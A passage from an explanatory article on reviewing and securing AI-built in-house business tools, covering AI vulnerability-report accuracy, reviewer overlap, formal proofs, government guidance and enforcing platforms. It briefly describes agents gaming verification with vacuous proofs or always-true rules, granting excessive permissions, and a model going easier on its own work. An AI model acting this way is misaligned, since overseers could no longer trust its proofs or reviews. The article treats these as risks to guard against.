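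Neither figure measures false alarms. In the audit of 200 applications, later checks confirmed only 56% of the distinct faults that the AI auditors reported. Some of the rest were real weaknesses that an outsider couldn't exploit, and a few of those might matter inside a company.

Results from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives security researchers access to its models to look for vulnerabilities, vary even more. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are true. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the project's reports and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Six were real but of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers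 with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The gap may exist partly because Anthropic now sends some maintainers reports that no person has checked. It may also exist because curl, which experts have examined for decades, has few faults left, and false alarms make up a larger share of reports when faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of faulty functions and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. In a program with 50 faulty functions out of 1,000, it raises 35 real alarms and 19 false ones, so about two in three are real. If only two of the 1,000 functions are faulty, it raises one or two real alarms and about 20 false ones.

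The expense tool is probably more like the program with 50 faults, so most alarms should be worth reading at first. As the company repairs the tool, a larger share of the alarms will be false, and the analyst has no way to tell which. Another AI model can help sort them. Surikov cites SAST-Genius, a 2025 system that used a model this way and removed 91% of a scanner's false alarms. That figure doesn't show how many real faults the model also discarded.

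### When finding outruns fixing

Finding faults in software protects nobody until someone fixes them. By 2 November 2026, Glasswing had produced 37,966 findings. Poireault reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 4,866 vulnerabilities as reported to maintainers and only 217 as fixed. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks.

The real number of repairs must be higher than 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits the faults that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Even for open-source software the ledger looks incomplete, since VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells security products and has been openly sceptical of the project, but Anthropic describes the same bottleneck. In October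 it had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand.

A company repairing its own tool doesn't depend on volunteers' spare time, as curl does, because the analyst's agent can write a repair in minutes. Somebody still has to decide whether the fault is real and whether the repair broke anything. The company would do better to scan one tool and deal with the results than to scan all its tools without acting on the reports.

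### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Adding a second AI reviewer costs little, but how much safer two approvals are than one depends on whether the reviewers miss the same faults.

Suppose a program has 100 faults and each reviewer catches 70. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 70% of the 30 faults the first missed, leaving 9. If they miss the same faults, all 30 remain.

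Two reviewers can miss many of the same faults even if neither copies the other, because some faults are hard for both. Suppose 75 of the 100 faults are general ones, such as injection, and 25 break a rule specific to the company. An AI reviewer catches 90% of the general faults but only 10% of the company ones, because nobody has told it the rules, for a total of 70. The second reviewer could be another AI model with the same abilities, or a colleague from finance who can't read code but knows the expense policy and tries to break it through the software's interface. The colleague catches 60% of the company faults and 10% of the general ones.

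| Who reviews | General faults missed (of 75) | Company faults missed (of 25) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI model | 7.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Two AI models | 0.75 | 20.25 | 21 |
| One AI model and the colleague | 6.75 | 9 | 15.75 |

The colleague adds more to the review than a second AI model would, even though the colleague alone would find fewer than a quarter of the faults and the model alone would find 70%. These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever the second reviewer is good at finding the faults that the first tends to miss. Giving the AI reviewer a written list of the company's rules might have much the same effect.

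#### Models that review their own work

The overlap between the faults that the writer and the reviewer miss should be greatest when one model does both jobs. If the model overlooked a check while writing the code, it may overlook it again during the review. The evidence is mixed. Agents often recognised faults they had copied when asked, but one of Anthropic's models was slightly more lenient towards work labelled as Claude's.

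In Surikov's test, each model reviewed its own drafts. Opus 4.8 gained least from this, with its review removing only 9% of the findings. Surikov attributes this to its first drafts being the cleanest, but a cleaner draft doesn't necessarily lead to a smaller percentage reduction. The faults left in Opus's drafts may also have been mostly ones it doesn't detect, whether writing or reviewing. Adding the scanners' findings to the review increased the reduction to 29%, which fits this explanation, though the scanners' double role would also produce some of that increase.

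Surikov did not pair different models and names that as a next step, so the study can't show whether a reviewing model from another company would have done better. Using one seems a sensible precaution, but models from different companies share many habits, and the clearest evidence for mixing reviewers is for combining people with models. When researchers compared security tests written by GPT-5 with tests written by human experts, each set caught insecure programs that the other missed.

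### What a proof covers

A test of the expense tool tries particular claims. Formal verification instead produces a mathematical proof that the code has a stated property for every possible claim, and a small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. The property might be:

*Always: if the tool has paid a claim, someone other than the claimant approved it.*

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

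The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test's expected result into the property that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library.

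*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) indicates the scale of AI-written proofs in its title, although *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. Nobody has to read all those lines, because a proof checker verifies them. This makes proofs attractive to a firm that is short of reviewers. Its staff can read a one-sentence property instead of 8,000 lines of code.

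The one sentence then has to be right. Anthropic's proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a simplified model of a particular processor and operating system, and don't rule out other kinds of bug. The expense tool could be proved never to crash and still pay every claim to the wrong person.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions that people tend to confuse: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proven statement refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what people wanted. Suppose the analyst asks for a proof that approvals are secure. The agent could prove that the approval function always returns yes or no, which is true but doesn't show that approvals are secure. Or it could define a rule called "properly approved" that every claim satisfies, and prove that the tool only pays properly approved claims. The paper proposes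 an automatic check that would catch some proofs unconnected to the specification, but it can't detect a rule that is always true.

For in-house tools, the bigger problem is that the specification may not exist. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) notes that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". The expense tool grew out of several days of prompts, and nobody wrote down who may approve what. If the agent works out the rules from its own code, it will prove that the code follows those rules, but not that the rules are right. The sales department's £2,000 limit would pass as a rule whether the finance director agreed to it or the agent introduced it by mistake.

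In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, but their argument limits what the company can promise about its product. They also point out that writing a specification finds bugs even when it doesn't lead to a full proof. When the head of Claude Code had a model formally describe some of Anthropic's software, this led to 16 pull requests with fixes.

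The analyst could get some of this benefit without any mathematics by writing the approval rules on one page and having the finance director sign it. The page would give an AI reviewer something to compare the code with, and an agent could later try to prove that the code follows one or two of the most important rules. Anthropic's project shows that proofs about crashes in software libraries are feasible, but it doesn't show how well the method works for business rules.

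### Official advice from Canada and Britain

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its guidance on vibe coding, ITSM.60.043, on 26 October 2026. Its main principle is that a firm should require more review, testing and approval as the risk of a tool rises. The Centre also suggests building larger projects through a series of prompts instead of a single one, so that the user can test the result of each step. It warns that producing secure software still takes technical expertise, which limits what the analyst can safely do alone.

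In the March 2026 post *Vibe check: AI may replace SaaS (but not for a while)*, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's NCSC, wrote that AI-generated code currently poses an intolerable risk for many organisations, and suggested six safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they include coding tools that write secure code by default, AI review of all code whoever wrote it, and automation of tasks such as documentation and testing.

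Two of Chismon's suggestions don't depend on the quality of the code. One is to use fixed rules to limit what a program can do, "rather than expecting an AI to limit another AI", as ITPro quotes the post. The other is to run programs on platforms that protect the organisation's data even if the code is poor. These suit the analyst's situation best because nobody has to read the code.

In the post, Chismon also hopes for a future in which AI-written software is more tightly restricted by default than the best SaaS product. One reasonable argument for this is that people neglect many protections, such as keeping an up-to-date list of the web addresses a program may contact, because they are tedious, and an agent doesn't get bored. SaaS also isn't a very high standard. Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief* mentions long-standing problems with SaaS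 access controls and settings.

The evidence so far is mixed. Agents left out fewer protections when asked for production-ready code, but OpenAI also found that its agent sometimes gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed. The NCSC acknowledges that this is a hope. The Record quotes it as saying that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce" to make the future safer.

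### Three tools and the review each gets

A firm that wants to follow the Canadian principle has to decide what counts as risky. It can mostly do this by asking what data a tool holds, what the tool has permission to do, and how many people or systems it can reach. The table applies these questions to three tools that staff at the 300-person company might build. The reviews it suggests do not come from a published standard.

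| | Meeting-room display | Leave-booking tool | Expense tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Room names and times | Absences, some for medical reasons | Bank details and receipts |
| Permissions | Reads one calendar | Changes leave records | Sends payment instructions |
| Reach | One office | All staff | All staff and the bank |
| Review before use | Automatic scan | Scan, AI review against written rules, and a colleague who tries to see other people's records | The same, plus a programmer who reads the approval and payment code, and an outside penetration test |
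| Review of changes | Automatic scan | Scan and AI review, with a programmer checking changes to access rules | A programmer approves every change |

The most worrying answer should decide the level of review, not the average of the answers. A script that only one person uses has almost no reach, but if it can send payments, it needs the same review as the expense tool. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, also suggests asking whether anyone would notice a failure in time. Someone would complain about a blank meeting-room display within the hour, but a missing approval check could go unnoticed for a year.

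Sorting tools this way makes the review load manageable. If the company's one programmer divided five hours equally among the 20 weekly changes, each would get 15 minutes. But if 14 of the changes are to tools like the display, four are to tools like the leave tool and two are to tools like the expense tool, the programmer could skip the 14 and spend half an hour on each of the four and an hour and a half on each of the two. The total would still be five hours, and the riskiest changes would get six times as much review time.

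The drawback is that nobody reads the code of 14 tools, which is acceptable only while they stay harmless. Tools tend to gain features. For example, someone may ask for the meeting-room display to show who booked each room and then why, and it could end up containing the names of people attending disciplinary hearings. A firm should reconsider a tool's level whenever it gains new data, permissions or users. The builder shouldn't make that decision alone, because they may not recognise the risk and have a reason to prefer less review.

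### Keeping track of the tools

A company can't review a tool it doesn't know about. TechTarget recommends that, instead of banning vibe coding, firms keep an inventory of what staff use and build, define approved places to build it, and keep logs and a version history. An inventory entry can be a short record of what the tool does, what data it holds, what it can change, who owns it and when someone last reviewed it.

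The tool's owner should be a named current employee, not a department. They are responsible for the tool's rules, for noticing when it goes wrong and for handing it over before they leave. They don't need to be able to read code as long as they know who can.

An expiry date stops forgotten tools from running indefinitely. For example, the expense tool could stop accepting new claims unless its owner renews it every six months. It should keep its old records, which the company may need for tax purposes. It should also give plenty of warning, because a payment tool that shuts down on the last day of the month would cause the disruption that oversight is meant to prevent. Renewal is also a good time to repeat the security checks, especially if the agent that maintains the tool has switched to a new model.

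These practices are sensible, but they are based on advice and general experience. No published trial seems to have compared firms that use inventories, owners, expiry dates or risk levels with firms that don't. Inventories that rely on staff filling in forms also tend to miss software built by people who bypass the IT department.

### Platforms that enforce the rules

A shared platform gets around some of this reluctance by making the approved way to publish a tool the easiest way. The company sets up the platform, staff publish what their agents build on it, and it handles the parts that agents often get wrong. Every tool on it appears in the inventory automatically.

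If the analyst publishes the expense tool there, the platform makes each visitor log in with their company account before any of the tool's code runs. The database restricts which records each person can see, so an employee who requests a colleague's claims gets nothing, even if the agent forgot to build that check into the tool. The tool can contact only addresses on an approved list, and it can make payments only through a separate service that requires a second person's approval. The agent can change the tool's code but not these rules.

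The NCSC has this kind of fixed limit in mind. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends adding security instructions to every session with an agent. Because the agent treats these only as guidance, Thoughtworks similarly says companies should back them with automatic checks that reject unsafe code, exposed passwords and overly broad permissions.

Indirect evidence supports platforms more strongly than it supports the other organisational measures. Excessive permissions contributed to most of the public incidents, and broken access control was the most common fault in the audited applications. A good platform would address both. But no study has compared the same tools on and off a platform, so nobody knows how many faults one would prevent.

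Platforms also have their own risks. Somebody has to set the database rules correctly, because the platform will enforce a bad rule too, such as one that gives every manager access to every claim. A fault in the platform can expose all the tools at once, as the flaw in Base44's private apps could have done. A platform also protects only the tools that are on it, as WorkOS learned from the sales tool it hadn't moved.

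The company can test some of these measures itself. A programmer could put ten known faults into a copy of the expense tool that holds only invented data, for instance by removing the check that stops people approving their own claims. The company would then see how many faults the scanner, the AI reviewer and the finance colleague each find, and how many the platform stops from doing harm. Ten faults are too few to give precise rates, but the programmer could spend next week's five hours on the kinds of fault that get past all four.
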